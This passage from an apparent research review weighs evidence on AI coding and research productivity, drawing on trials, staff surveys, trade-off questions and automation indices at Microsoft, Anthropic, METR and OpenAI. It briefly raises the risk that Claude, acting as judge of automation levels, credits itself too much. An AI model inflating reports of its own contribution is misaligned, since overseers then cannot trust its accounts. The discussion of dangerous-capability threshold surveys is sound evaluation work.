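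The 24 percent gain is far smaller than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but the two figures measure different things. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24 percent comes on top of any gain from earlier AI tools. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's output across weeks. Engineers merged 15 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50 percent more when they used it on five days or more. These figures are weaker evidence of cause and effect. An engineer who spends the week in meetings will probably use agents less and merge fewer pull requests, so agent use and merged pull requests would rise and fall together even if agents had no effect on output.

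An initial gain can also fade. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (He et al., 2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor. According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, the projects produced more code at first, but the gain shrank in the second month and was gone by the third. At Microsoft, the gain was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. The Microsoft gain may have lasted longer because the agents of 2026 are better. Or the average for a whole project may fall as less enthusiastic members start using the tool, which would not affect a study that follows the same engineers throughout.

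Sarkar, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of Cursor users and found that companies merged 39 percent more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default. Schulz reports this figure in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, an article on the website of Cursor, which sells the tool.

A merged pull request may never reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked software from the first line of code to its release, using data on more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

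Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50 percent, and releases of finished software by 30 percent. The figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, because they cannot release software directly (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

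The gains shrank at each step. Agents that work alongside the developer led to 741 percent more lines of code, 65 percent more pull requests and 20 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines what the previous stage produced with more human work, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for that work. If the two inputs have equal weight, the output of a stage is

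Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is what arrives from the previous stage and H is human work, both set to 1 before AI. Doubling X raises output by 21 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 percent.

The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen in any of the four.

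The study's largest percentages should be treated with some caution because people may adopt a coding tool just as they start a busy project. The researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, but this can't account for what developers planned to do next. The study's estimate for autocomplete is also well above the 14 percent rise in commits that Cui and colleagues found in randomized trials of Copilot, though that figure was imprecise. The finding that the effect is smaller for releases than for code is more reliable than the size of any one effect, since enthusiasm for a new project should increase releases as well.

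### What trials can still measure

Trials can still compare one AI tool with another, since nobody then has to work without AI. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) studied regular copilot users as they worked with both a copilot, which offers chat and code suggestions, and an agent. The agent reduced users' effort and completed some tasks they might not have managed, but ensuring that they understood what it was doing remained a problem. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 used the same kind of comparison.

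Researchers could in principle multiply such results. If people do a task 1.5 times as fast with one model as without AI, and 1.8 times as fast with its successor as with the first model, the successor's speed uplift over no AI is 2.7. This works only if every comparison uses the same task, and someone still has to do the task without AI to measure the first model's uplift.

Companies can also randomize who gets a new agent first. Everyone keeps the tools they already have, so few people have a reason to refuse, and staff continue to do their normal work. But the wait has to be short, which can make the estimated effect imprecise. At the electronics manufacturer in Cui and colleagues' study, some teams got Copilot six weeks before others, and even with 3,054 developers, the estimated gain of 54 percent had a standard error of 43 percentage points.

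Measuring the full gain from AI still requires some people to work without it. METR has suggested shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. It could also give everyone a fixed task, so that they cannot hold back the work that AI helps with most, or randomly assign each person to work with or without AI throughout. Random assignment by person would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but METR expects it to lead to more refusals, because participants might have to work without AI for the entire trial.

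## What do company staff say in surveys, and can they judge?

Surveys avoid the main difficulty of these trials, because nobody has to work without AI to answer one. A company can poll a hundred engineers in a day and ask them about a model that nobody outside the company has used. But respondents have to imagine how their work would have gone without AI, and they can get this wrong. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

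### Anthropic's survey of August 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Its best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Respondents said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year before, and estimated that it raised their productivity by 50 percent on average, up from 20 percent (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic, 2025).

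Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered eight answers to its question about productivity. Respondents could say that they got less done than before, that nothing much had changed, or that they got more done "in the same time". Those who got more done chose from six bands, ranging from 0–20 percent more to over 100 percent more.

These bands make the average imprecise, especially at the top. Fourteen percent of respondents chose "over 100 percent", which covers both someone who slightly more than doubled their output and someone who produced ten times as much. If these people had tripled their output, and Anthropic counted each as a gain of 100 percent, the average for all respondents would be 14 percentage points too low. On the other hand, the survey offered six ways to report a gain and only one to report a loss, which may have encouraged people to report gains.

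Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as getting more done. They estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, including documentation, tests, dashboards and experiments that nobody would have thought worth doing by hand. Since Claude was involved in 59 percent of their work, about 16 percent of everything they did was new in this sense. If an engineer's output rises from 100 units to 150, and 16 percent of the 150 is new work, the engineer's other output has risen only to 126. The gain in value could then be as low as 26 percent if the new work is worth little.

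Anthropic also asked how Claude affected the time people spent on each kind of task and how much they produced. For most kinds of task, respondents reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Some people spent much more time on tasks with Claude, often because they had to clean up its code. But one said that Claude helped them persist with tasks they would previously have given up on, which would look like a loss in a survey that asked only about time.

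In some interviews, staff described gains that are hard to express as a multiple. An engineer who normally worked on parts of programs that users never see built a complex user interface with Claude, and said they could not have done it alone, so there is no sensible answer to how long it would have taken them without AI. A researcher who ran many copies of Claude on different approaches to one problem compared them to a million horses, rather than the faster car other people imagine.

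The interviews may also explain why the average gain was not larger. People gave Claude work that was easy to check, self-contained or boring, and kept most design decisions for themselves. One engineer didn't bother using it for anything that would take less than ten minutes. More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

Some downsides may appear only later, so a survey question about this month's output would not measure them. Engineers worried about losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work. A senior engineer regretted that junior colleagues came with fewer questions, although the engineer thought they were getting better answers and learning faster.

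Anthropic compared the survey with its software records. When its engineering organization adopted Claude Code, the number of pull requests merged per engineer per day rose 67 percent, which the company considers rough support for the reported gain of 50 percent. The records also contain some evidence of new work. In a sample of Claude Code sessions, 8.6 percent of tasks were "papercut fixes", small improvements that people said they would usually put off. This is well below the survey's figure of 27 percent for new work, but papercuts are only one kind of new work.

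The respondents may have been unusually enthusiastic. Sixty-eight of them answered messages in the company's Slack channels, and the other 64 were among 207 people the researchers contacted directly. The questionnaire began by asking staff for their names, and then asked how useful they found their employer's main product. Anthropic acknowledges that asking for names may have inflated the answers, and that people may have misremembered how they worked a year earlier.

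### Polls about new models

Anthropic publishes a system card for each major model, a report on its abilities and risks, and several of these have included staff polls. For Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, the company polled 16 people, who estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent. According to figures quoted in a comment on the article by Redwood Research, the mean estimate was 152 percent and the median was 100 percent, or twice as much output as without the model.

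With only 16 answers, one extreme answer can change the mean a lot. A reported gain of 700 percent adds almost 44 percentage points to the mean, but affects the median no more than a reported gain of 200 percent would.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports a wide range of answers about productivity with the model compared with no AI at all, with a geometric mean of about 4. METR describes this as a Slack poll of 130 people. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers, and it reduces the influence of extreme answers. For example, the geometric mean of 1.3 and 8 is 3.2, while the ordinary mean is 4.65.

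The typical answer seems to have risen from a median of two to a geometric mean of about four between models that Anthropic's staff were using only weeks or months apart. Some of the increase is probably real, because Mythos Preview was much more capable. But a median and a geometric mean are not strictly comparable, the company polled different numbers of people, and people tend to answer Slack polls quickly.

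Staff estimates also differ greatly from the one Amodei gave in a podcast in February 2026. Comments under the Redwood Research article quote him estimating that coding models gave a "total factor speed up" of 15 to 20 percent, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. He may have been describing the company's overall progress, which could speed up by 20 percent while many individuals doubled their output.

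Anthropic has used staff surveys to decide how dangerous a model might be, as well as how useful. In the Opus 4.6 survey, it asked 16 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five gave an answer other than "unlikely". After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met that threshold.

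METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes this survey. One of the five never answered the question directly. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 49 percent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Anthropic began the survey by explaining that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, the follow-ups could only lower the total.

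METR's criticisms of this survey all concern ways that employees might understate what the model can do, because a capable model was an unwelcome result. The usual worry is that AI companies' employees will exaggerate their models' abilities. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but relied on outside evidence for that conclusion.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a similar question to 18 people and did not follow up. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. The staff said the model was weak at judgment, checking its own work and managing vague tasks that last a week. Most evidently did not think a model could do a junior colleague's job just because it made people several times more productive.

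### The dispute over the fourfold figure

Redwood Research complained mainly that Anthropic had published a startling number without saying what it meant. Redwood wanted to know how the question was worded, how long people had spent answering it, and whether the company's leaders believed the result. Mythos Preview was not publicly available, so outsiders could not easily test it, and the poll was almost the only direct public evidence of how much the model sped up research.

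Taken literally, the figure could mean a fourfold serial labor acceleration, which Redwood Research thought very unlikely. It guessed 1.55 overall, 1.75 for research engineering alone, and about 1.3 for the earlier Opus 4.5. It also believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would answer closer to 1.5 than to 4.

If the true figure had been 4, Redwood Research would have cut its tentative estimate of the time until AI automates coding from about four years to 1.3 years. It would also have cut its estimate of the time until AI matches people at AI research from five years to two and a half.

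In the system card, Anthropic said that a gain on individual tasks does not produce an equal gain in research progress, and estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast, rather than four times as fast. But it also said that the fourfold figure matched its own experience of the model, which is partly why Redwood Research found its position hard to interpret.

Anthropic responded in the system card for its next model, Opus 4.7, by publishing more about the poll and how it interpreted the results. Redwood Research welcomed the extra detail. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a blog post about that card, describes further survey results for Mythos Preview. Most respondents did not expect Mythos Preview to become a full replacement for a junior researcher. They thought it would probably manage well-defined week-long tasks, and gave it almost even odds of managing ambiguous ones.

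One commenter on the Redwood Research article suggested that people who have just received a powerful model think first of the work that used to fill their week and now goes quickly, and have not yet noticed what will slow them down next. If an engineer spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week coding and a new model makes coding ten times faster, the same week's work takes 13 hours. The speed uplift is about 3, but the engineer might say 10 if thinking mainly of the coding.

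Anthropic found a similar pattern when it checked what staff said about particular discoveries. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some staff claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic followed up on each claim, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Since Anthropic checked only the positive claims, it would have missed any contributions that people underestimated.

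Redwood Research's figure of 1.55 is also a judgment, based on conversations with Anthropic employees, experience of using AI models and reasoning from earlier models. We therefore can't use it to tell how wrong the poll was. The two figures may also measure different things. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff report their speed uplift on new tasks, which is usually higher than value uplift.

### METR's survey of technical workers

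Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years and using coding agents for seven months.

METR asked people one question about speed and three about value. The first value question was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. METR also asked what fraction of that value they would have produced without AI, and how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would need to replace them.

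METR's respondents reported a median speed uplift of 3, and their medians on the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2. If Anthropic's staff were thinking about speed and the same ratios held there, a speed uplift of 4 would correspond to a value uplift between about 1.9 and 2.7. This adjustment is rough because Anthropic's researchers may differ from METR's respondents.

METR had expected an even larger gap between speed and value, because it thought many people would use AI for low-value extras, such as an academic's small website.

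The value questions could also be checked against one another. Someone who would have needed two months without AI should also say that they would have produced half the value in one month without it. The number of copies they give should be at least as high as the number of months, because several people have to divide up the work and coordinate. But the answers about months and the fraction of value were noticeably inconsistent, and the answers about copies were not clearly higher. The answers were still moderately correlated.

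Respondents therefore seem to have had a rough sense of how useful AI was to them, without being able to quantify it precisely. A company that asked only one of the three questions might have reported a gain of 40 percent or 100 percent, depending on the question.

In METR's survey, the median respondent recalled a value uplift of 1.3 in March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 for March 2027. The recalled figure is close to the speedup that developers in METR's early-2025 trial expected, but those developers were actually slower with AI. Agreement between people's estimates is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are right, although the survey respondents covered a much wider range of work than the trial.

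To find careless answers, METR gave each response points for problems such as claiming more experience with agents than with language models of any kind, or describing a drop in value alongside a large gain in speed. It removed 10 of 359 responses. Only about a third of respondents had no problems, and the most common problem was an impossible division of working time. Most of the main results barely change if METR removes more or fewer people, but the median for speed can change more. These checks can catch inattentive respondents but not those who are consistently too optimistic.

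The sample was also not random. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and METR suspects that those who did may have thought unusually hard about AI or have unusual views on using it. METR found other respondents on X and through its own contacts, who responded at much higher rates. About 70 percent of respondents were paid an average of $200. People who used AI more reported larger gains, so if heavy users were more likely to respond, the medians are too high for technical workers in general.

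METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR weakly favors the explanation that they knew about its earlier trial and corrected for people's tendency to overestimate. But the staff may have corrected too much, done different work, or had fewer chances to move into tasks where AI adds a lot of value. If the first explanation is right, briefly describing past overestimates at the start of a questionnaire might improve the answers, though it might also just teach respondents which answer the researchers expect.

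METR then examined the seven people who had put their gain at tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. Two had published work it could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the increase in value. Two others described AI abilities that seemed implausible. One appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, although METR thought the gain was in quantity or speed rather than value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge. Errors in all seven people's answers would hardly affect the medians but would distort an ordinary mean.

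### What would you give up to keep it?

To answer a direct question about uplift, respondents have to imagine a month without AI and calculate a ratio. In a trade-off question, they choose between AI and something else they value, such as pay or colleagues. Researchers can then work out the uplift from the point where respondents would find the two options equally good.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported on interviews with its researchers and on a survey. The median respondent, out of 101, said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, the most capable available.

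Suppose six members of a ten-person team would be as productive with agents as all ten would be without them. The agents then multiply the value of the six by 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7. This is a parallel labor acceleration, since it compares agents with extra staff. The equivalent serial labor acceleration would be lower, about 1.3 if λ, the exponent that discounts extra staff, were 0.5.

This calculation assumes that the four people who leave are as productive as those who stay. If the team could choose to lose its least productive members, and the remaining six normally did three-quarters of the work, agents would have to raise those six people's output by only a third to make up for the loss. But respondents may hesitate to give up colleagues they like, which would make agents look less valuable than they are. If the alternative to frontier agents is an older model, the answer measures only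 the difference between the two.

Trade-off questions are better than questions about speed at discouraging people from counting work that does not matter. A researcher might truthfully say that agents built a dashboard fifty times faster than anyone could by hand, but would not give up a colleague for it. Team leaders also have some practice choosing between staff and other resources, but rarely have to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI.

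METR asked respondents how much of their salary they would give up to keep AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29 percent. Someone who is paid exactly what they produce, and who would produce half as much without AI, should be willing to give up to half their salary. By the same reasoning, 29 percent implies that AI multiplies the value of a person's work by 1 ÷ 0.71, or about 1.4, which is at the bottom of the range from METR's direct questions.

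But most employees are not paid exactly what they produce, at least from month to month. If an engineer's output falls by half for a month, the employer bears most of the loss, so the engineer has little reason to pay half a salary to prevent it. Someone might also pay because AI makes work more pleasant. The answers varied enormously, and some people offered more than their entire estimated salary. METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate those salaries from respondents' employers and locations, which added more error. METR considers the evidence weak.

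Nobody in METR's survey had to give up any money. METR suggests that future surveys give the question real consequences by taking away some respondents' AI tools for a month with a certain probability. It also suggests asking employers what they would accept, since they receive most of the value, and asking people what they would sacrifice to keep other useful tools. If someone would also give up 29 percent of their salary to keep their calendar software, their answer about AI would be much weaker evidence of its value.

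### How far can anyone trust the answers?

People who use AI every day gradually forget what work was like without it. They know how long their tasks take now, but they have to remember or imagine how long those tasks would take without AI, which gets harder as the tools improve and their jobs change. Someone who has only worked at the company with agents has no earlier experience there to compare with. Excitement about a new model, a wish to please an employer and a sense of which answer is expected can all make the estimate less accurate.

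Yet researchers can't say how large the resulting error is for today's tools. METR knows of only one study, its own trial from early 2025, that compared people's estimates of their gains with their actual gains on the same measure. That trial had 16 developers, who used much weaker AI than today's. Surveys elsewhere have usually found larger gains than experiments. But most of the relevant experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later, so better tools may explain part of the difference.

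Surveys can also be more reliable for comparisons than for absolute numbers. If everyone overstates their productivity by half, a real rise from 1.2 to 1.6 will appear in a survey as a rise from 1.8 to 2.4. Both survey figures are too high, but they still show the correct increase of a third. This works only if the wording, the respondents and their optimism stay about the same between surveys, which is not true of the polls in Anthropic's system cards.

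The alternatives to staff surveys also have problems. Standard benchmarks are easy to repeat but tend to overstate how well models do on real work. Randomized trials are expensive, and become more so as tasks done by hand take longer relative to tasks done with AI. Companies' usage records cover a huge number of tasks but don't show what people would have done without AI. A staff survey can cover an unreleased model and work that a company would never let outsiders observe, so even a flawed survey may give the earliest warning that research is speeding up.

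The 2026 figures are best read as evidence that technical staff find AI very useful, and more useful than a year earlier. They are much weaker evidence for any specific size of gain. A poll result of a fourfold gain should raise an outsider's estimate somewhat, because staff know things about their work that outsiders don't. But the estimate should stay well below fourfold until the company explains what it asked or offers other evidence that supports the figure.

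### How to run a better survey

METR mainly advises AI companies to ask about value and to define it carefully. If a survey asks how much more people get done, each respondent has to choose a definition, and many will choose speed. METR also recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, how much AI has increased the value of other employees' work. Managers already decide how much to spend on AI tools, so METR expects their answers to be better grounded and less biased. But managers may see less of the time their staff spend correcting agents, and a manager who has approved a large AI budget has a reason to think it was worth the money.

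Redwood Research would also rather hear from employees who understand the different definitions of uplift and take an interest in forecasting than from a representative sample of staff. Ideally, it would have an outside organization interview staff using the same questions at every company. This would make it harder for a company to choose wording that suits it and give staff less reason to please their employer.

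METR also recommends larger samples and wants companies to describe how long respondents had used the model and what access they had. When a survey asks how likely a model is to cross a dangerous threshold, METR would let people give any percentage, or at least offer an answer such as "less than 1 percent". It would also use a neutral title and headings. Many participants in METR's own survey complained of fatigue, so it plans to make the next one shorter.

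METR also wants to survey the same people again over time. If they still report a value uplift of about 2 in March 2027, either their prediction of 2.5 was too optimistic or their idea of what counts as value has changed.

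## How do researchers spend their time, and how much of the work do AI agents do?

An employee who estimates their overall productivity has to judge every part of the job at once. Time allocation splits the problem into smaller ones. Analysts list the tasks in a job, estimate the share of working hours each one takes, judge how much of each AI does, and add up the products:

AI's share of the work = Σ sᵢaᵢ

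Here sᵢ is the share of human hours that task i takes, and aᵢ is the part of the task that AI does, from 0 to 1. Suppose a researcher had a 40-hour week with four kinds of task before adopting agents:

| Task | Hours without AI | Share of hours | Part AI does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning experiments | 4 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Writing code | 20 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Monitoring runs | 8 | 20% | 80% | 16% |
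| Analyzing results | 8 | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Total | 40 | 100% | | 51% |

AI does about half of this job. The researcher doesn't have to imagine a whole month without AI, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the hours and the ratings. If planning and coding each actually took 30 percent of the time, AI's share would be 39 percent instead of 51.

### Finding out where the hours go

People who keep a time diary write down what they are doing during the day or soon afterward. Diaries depend little on memory, but they are tedious, and people may stop filling them in during their busiest weeks. A less tedious method is to ask people at random moments what they are doing. With 100 responses, the estimate for a task that takes 20 percent of the time could easily fall anywhere from 12 to 28 percent. With 1,000, the range narrows to 17.5 to 22.5 percent.

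Asking people to recall how they spent the past month is much quicker, but many people are bad at it. In METR's survey of technical workers, the most common problem with the answers was an impossible division of working time. People may also remember a crisis that took one afternoon better than a routine check that takes ten minutes every day.

Companies can also infer hours from work records, such as chat messages, documents and changes to code. This takes no effort from staff and can cover past months when nobody kept a diary. But records of what people produced don't measure how long it took. A researcher who thinks all morning and then sends a two-line message leaves fewer records than a colleague who spends the morning chatting with an agent. Such an analysis therefore tends to miss thinking, reading and conversation, and if AI does little of that work, the analysis will overstate AI's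 share of the total.

Agents also make it harder to record what someone worked on in a given hour. Someone who writes a report while three agents run is making progress on four tasks, but a diary with one entry per hour would probably include only the report. Developers in METR's second trial had the same difficulty reporting how long each task had taken.

### Grading how much AI does

The most widely used list of research tasks at AI companies comes from Epoch AI. It has six categories, from "decide" to "communicate", each with subcategories. "Run", for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large groups of computers working, and keeping the service that customers use stable. Epoch AI split a task in two if AI might automate its parts at very different times. It divided work that requires research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, into especially narrow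 tasks because people disagree about how well AI can do such work.

Companies now use the labels AL0 to AL5 for Epoch AI's six grades of automation. The examples in the last column are illustrative and do not come from Epoch AI.

| Level | Who does the work | Monitoring a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing | An engineer watches the run unaided |
| AL1, marginal | AI is occasionally convenient, but people work as before | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
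| AL2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, and a person reviews everything | AI summarizes the logs and the engineer looks for problems |
| AL3, collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions | The engineer tells an agent which fault to investigate and which repair to try |
| AL4, leads | AI does most of the task from a broad request, and a person supervises and approves | The engineer asks an agent to keep the run healthy and approves its repairs |
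| AL5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | The agent keeps the run healthy by itself |

Anthropic's history covers much of this scale. According to Anthropic, its staff wrote code and documents themselves until 2023. For the next two years they copied short pieces of code from chatbots, which would be about AL1 or AL2. From 2025 they had agents that could write and edit whole files, which is AL3 or higher, depending on how closely staff direct them.

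The levels are ordered but not evenly spaced. Going from AL0 to AL1 might save a few minutes a week, while going from AL4 to AL5 frees the supervisor entirely. Treating AL4 as 80 percent automated and putting 0.8 into the formula would therefore be misleading. It is safer to report the share of working hours at each level.

Epoch AI also warns that some tasks may disappear before AI learns to do them. For instance, people write memos to summarize their findings for colleagues, but AI systems might share what they learn in other ways. A company could then automate its research while the task "write a memo" stayed at AL2.

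### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic uses these levels in its R&D Automation Index, one of a set of measures it introduced in September 2026. It will publish the measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and identified about 15,000 tasks in model development. It sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes, of which 378 are the most detailed categories, with an average of about 40 sampled tasks each.

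Claude then investigated how people did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Anthropic weighted the tasks by human working time to combine the results, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Anthropic found that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

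"Led" here means AL4, so a person still supervised all of that 26 percent. In one example, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer's part may have taken two minutes or an hour. We therefore can't read the 26 percent as the share of working hours Anthropic has saved or the share of its staff it could do without.

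The figure is also much lower than Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code, which was already above 80 percent in May. Both figures can be right, because Claude may write every line of a program while an engineer decides how it should work and tells Claude what to write at each step. That task is only at AL3.

### How a threshold can turn steady progress into a jump

A count of the work at AL4 or above ignores all progress below that level. Suppose a company has ten tasks of equal length, and a judge says that AI "leads" a task once AI does at least 75 percent of the work. In February, AI does 60 percent of the first task, 61 percent of the second, and so on up to 69 percent of the tenth. AI's share of each task then rises by two percentage points a month.

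In April, AI still leads none of the tasks. It leads one in May, three in June, five in July and seven in August. In six months, the share of work that AI leads has risen from zero to 70 percent, while the average part of each task that AI does has risen only from 64.5 to 76.5 percent. By October, AI leads all ten tasks, so the measure can't rise further even if AI keeps improving at the same rate.

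Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. If nearly all the work that Claude led in August was already at AL3 in February, about a quarter of the work moved up one level in six months. That is still substantial, but it sounds less dramatic than a 26-fold increase. If that work was at AL1 or AL2 in February, the change was much bigger. Comparing the whole distribution of levels in both months would therefore be more informative than comparing only the top.

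The result also depends on how finely the company divides its tasks. Suppose a ten-hour task has two equal parts, and AI does one by itself and collaborates on the other. A judge who grades the whole task might choose AL4, which counts all ten hours as led by AI. If the company lists the parts as separate tasks, only five hours count as led by AI.

### Can Claude grade its own work?

An AI judge makes an index of this size practical, since few companies would ask staff to grade thousands of tasks every few months. But the judge has to rely on written records, which probably contain more detail about what agents did than about what people thought. It might wrongly classify a project as led by Claude if a researcher worked out the approach beforehand but never wrote it down. Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake about some of Mythos Preview's early research contributions.

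Even random errors can raise the measured share of work at AL4, because far more work is at AL3. Suppose the judge mistakes a tenth of AL3 work for AL4 and a tenth of AL4 work for AL3. If these two levels together make up 90 percent of the work, a true AL4 share of about 21 percent would appear as 26 percent.

The February result is some evidence against errors this large. If most work was already at AL3 then, a judge that wrongly rated a tenth of it AL4 would have reported far more than 1 percent at AL4. This argument is weaker if little work was at AL3 in February, or if the records have since become more detailed because staff use agents more.

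Anthropic could test the judge by taking a random sample of the tasks and having the people who did them grade them too. It could also have another company's model grade them, which would help show whether Claude tends to give itself too much credit.

### Which hours should count?

Once AI automates a task, people spend less time on it, so an index weighted by current human hours gives it less weight. For example, if the AI's part of each task takes no human time, the researcher with the 40-hour week now needs 19.6 hours for the same work: 4 for planning, 8 for coding, 1.6 for monitoring and 6 for analysis. AI's share of the work is 39 percent when weighted by these hours, compared with 51 percent with the original hours.

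If AI then takes over monitoring completely, the current-hours index falls from 39 to 35 percent even though AI is doing more of the work, because monitoring no longer takes any human hours and drops out of the index. The index that uses the old hours rises from 51 to 55 percent.

But the old-hours index can overstate how much automation has achieved because it leaves out the work that AI creates. If the researcher in the original example spends six hours a week instructing agents and checking their output, the work that used to take 40 hours now takes 25.6, a saving of 36 percent, even though AI does 51 percent of the old job. As agents take over more of the old tasks, the index could approach 100 percent while staff still work full time supervising agents and doing the tasks that agents do badly.

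A company might instead weight tasks by how long they would take a person without AI. This keeps automated tasks in the index, but task substitution inflates the total. In the earlier example of analyses and dashboards, the dashboards took 8 hours of a 40-hour week with AI. By hand, the same week's work would have taken 120 hours, including 80 for the dashboards. If AI led the work on the dashboards and only assisted with the analyses, the share of work it led would be zero when weighted by hours from before AI, 20 percent by current hours, and 67 percent by the hours needed without AI. The dashboards provided 24 percent of the week's value.

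Anthropic's sample comes from July 2026, when staff had already been using agents for some time. Weights based on the hours people worked that month would therefore give little weight to tasks that agents had mostly taken over, and the 26 percent would understate Claude's part in the work people did before AI. No measured task reached AL5, and that result does not depend on the weights. But a fully automated process may run for months without anyone mentioning it on Slack, so it could be missing from the sample.

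Statistical agencies handle a similar problem in price indices by regularly updating the weights and linking each period's change to the next. Anthropic could do the same, or publish two versions of the index, one weighted by old hours and one by current hours. If both rose, readers could be confident that Claude was doing more of the work. If the current-hours version stalled while the old-hours version kept rising, people would probably be concentrating on work Claude still could not do.

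A task's importance can also differ from its share of researchers' time. In 2024, the eight researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* said that coming up with hypotheses was quick and implementing them took most of the time, but that research needed both. An idea that takes an hour can determine whether the next thousand hours of coding are useful, yet an index weighted by time would give the idea a thousandth of the coding's weight.

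These totals therefore make it easy to miss AI's part in forming ideas. In interviews for OpenAI's November 2026 report, the company's researchers still criticized agents' research judgment. They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's Codex agent had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last, according to The Rundown AI.

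### Where OpenAI's researchers direct their effort

OpenAI has also used Epoch AI's list, but to classify what its agents write, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and produce). In January 2026, most of these tokens went into code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were writing more in every category, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the total.

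Token counts are a poor guide to how important the work is or how much human time it replaces. A decision to cancel a project can take one sentence, while a long program can take tens of thousands of tokens. An agent that tries the same failed repair twenty times produces more tokens than one that succeeds on the first try.

The increase in technical help coincided with a change in how people spent their time. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on improving other systems. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel to which those requests had moved. This evidence doesn't rely on an AI judge or on people's memories, but more reliable infrastructure could also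 have reduced the need for help.

In November, OpenAI estimated which research areas its staff were working on by classifying their contributions and tallying them in workweeks. Contributions to safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, rose by 77 percent between January and September and had the largest absolute increase of any area. OpenAI attributed the increase to new hires, staff who moved from other areas, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI considers the tally a proxy for where people directed their effort, not a full count of their hours.

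The amount of safety work can increase by 77 percent while its share of all research stays the same, for example if it goes from 10 workweeks out of 100 to 17.7 out of 177. The tally also divides work by subject instead of by kind of task. A safety researcher and a researcher who trains larger models may both spend most of the week debugging code, so these figures can't serve as the weights for an index like Anthropic's.

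### How often do agents succeed without help?

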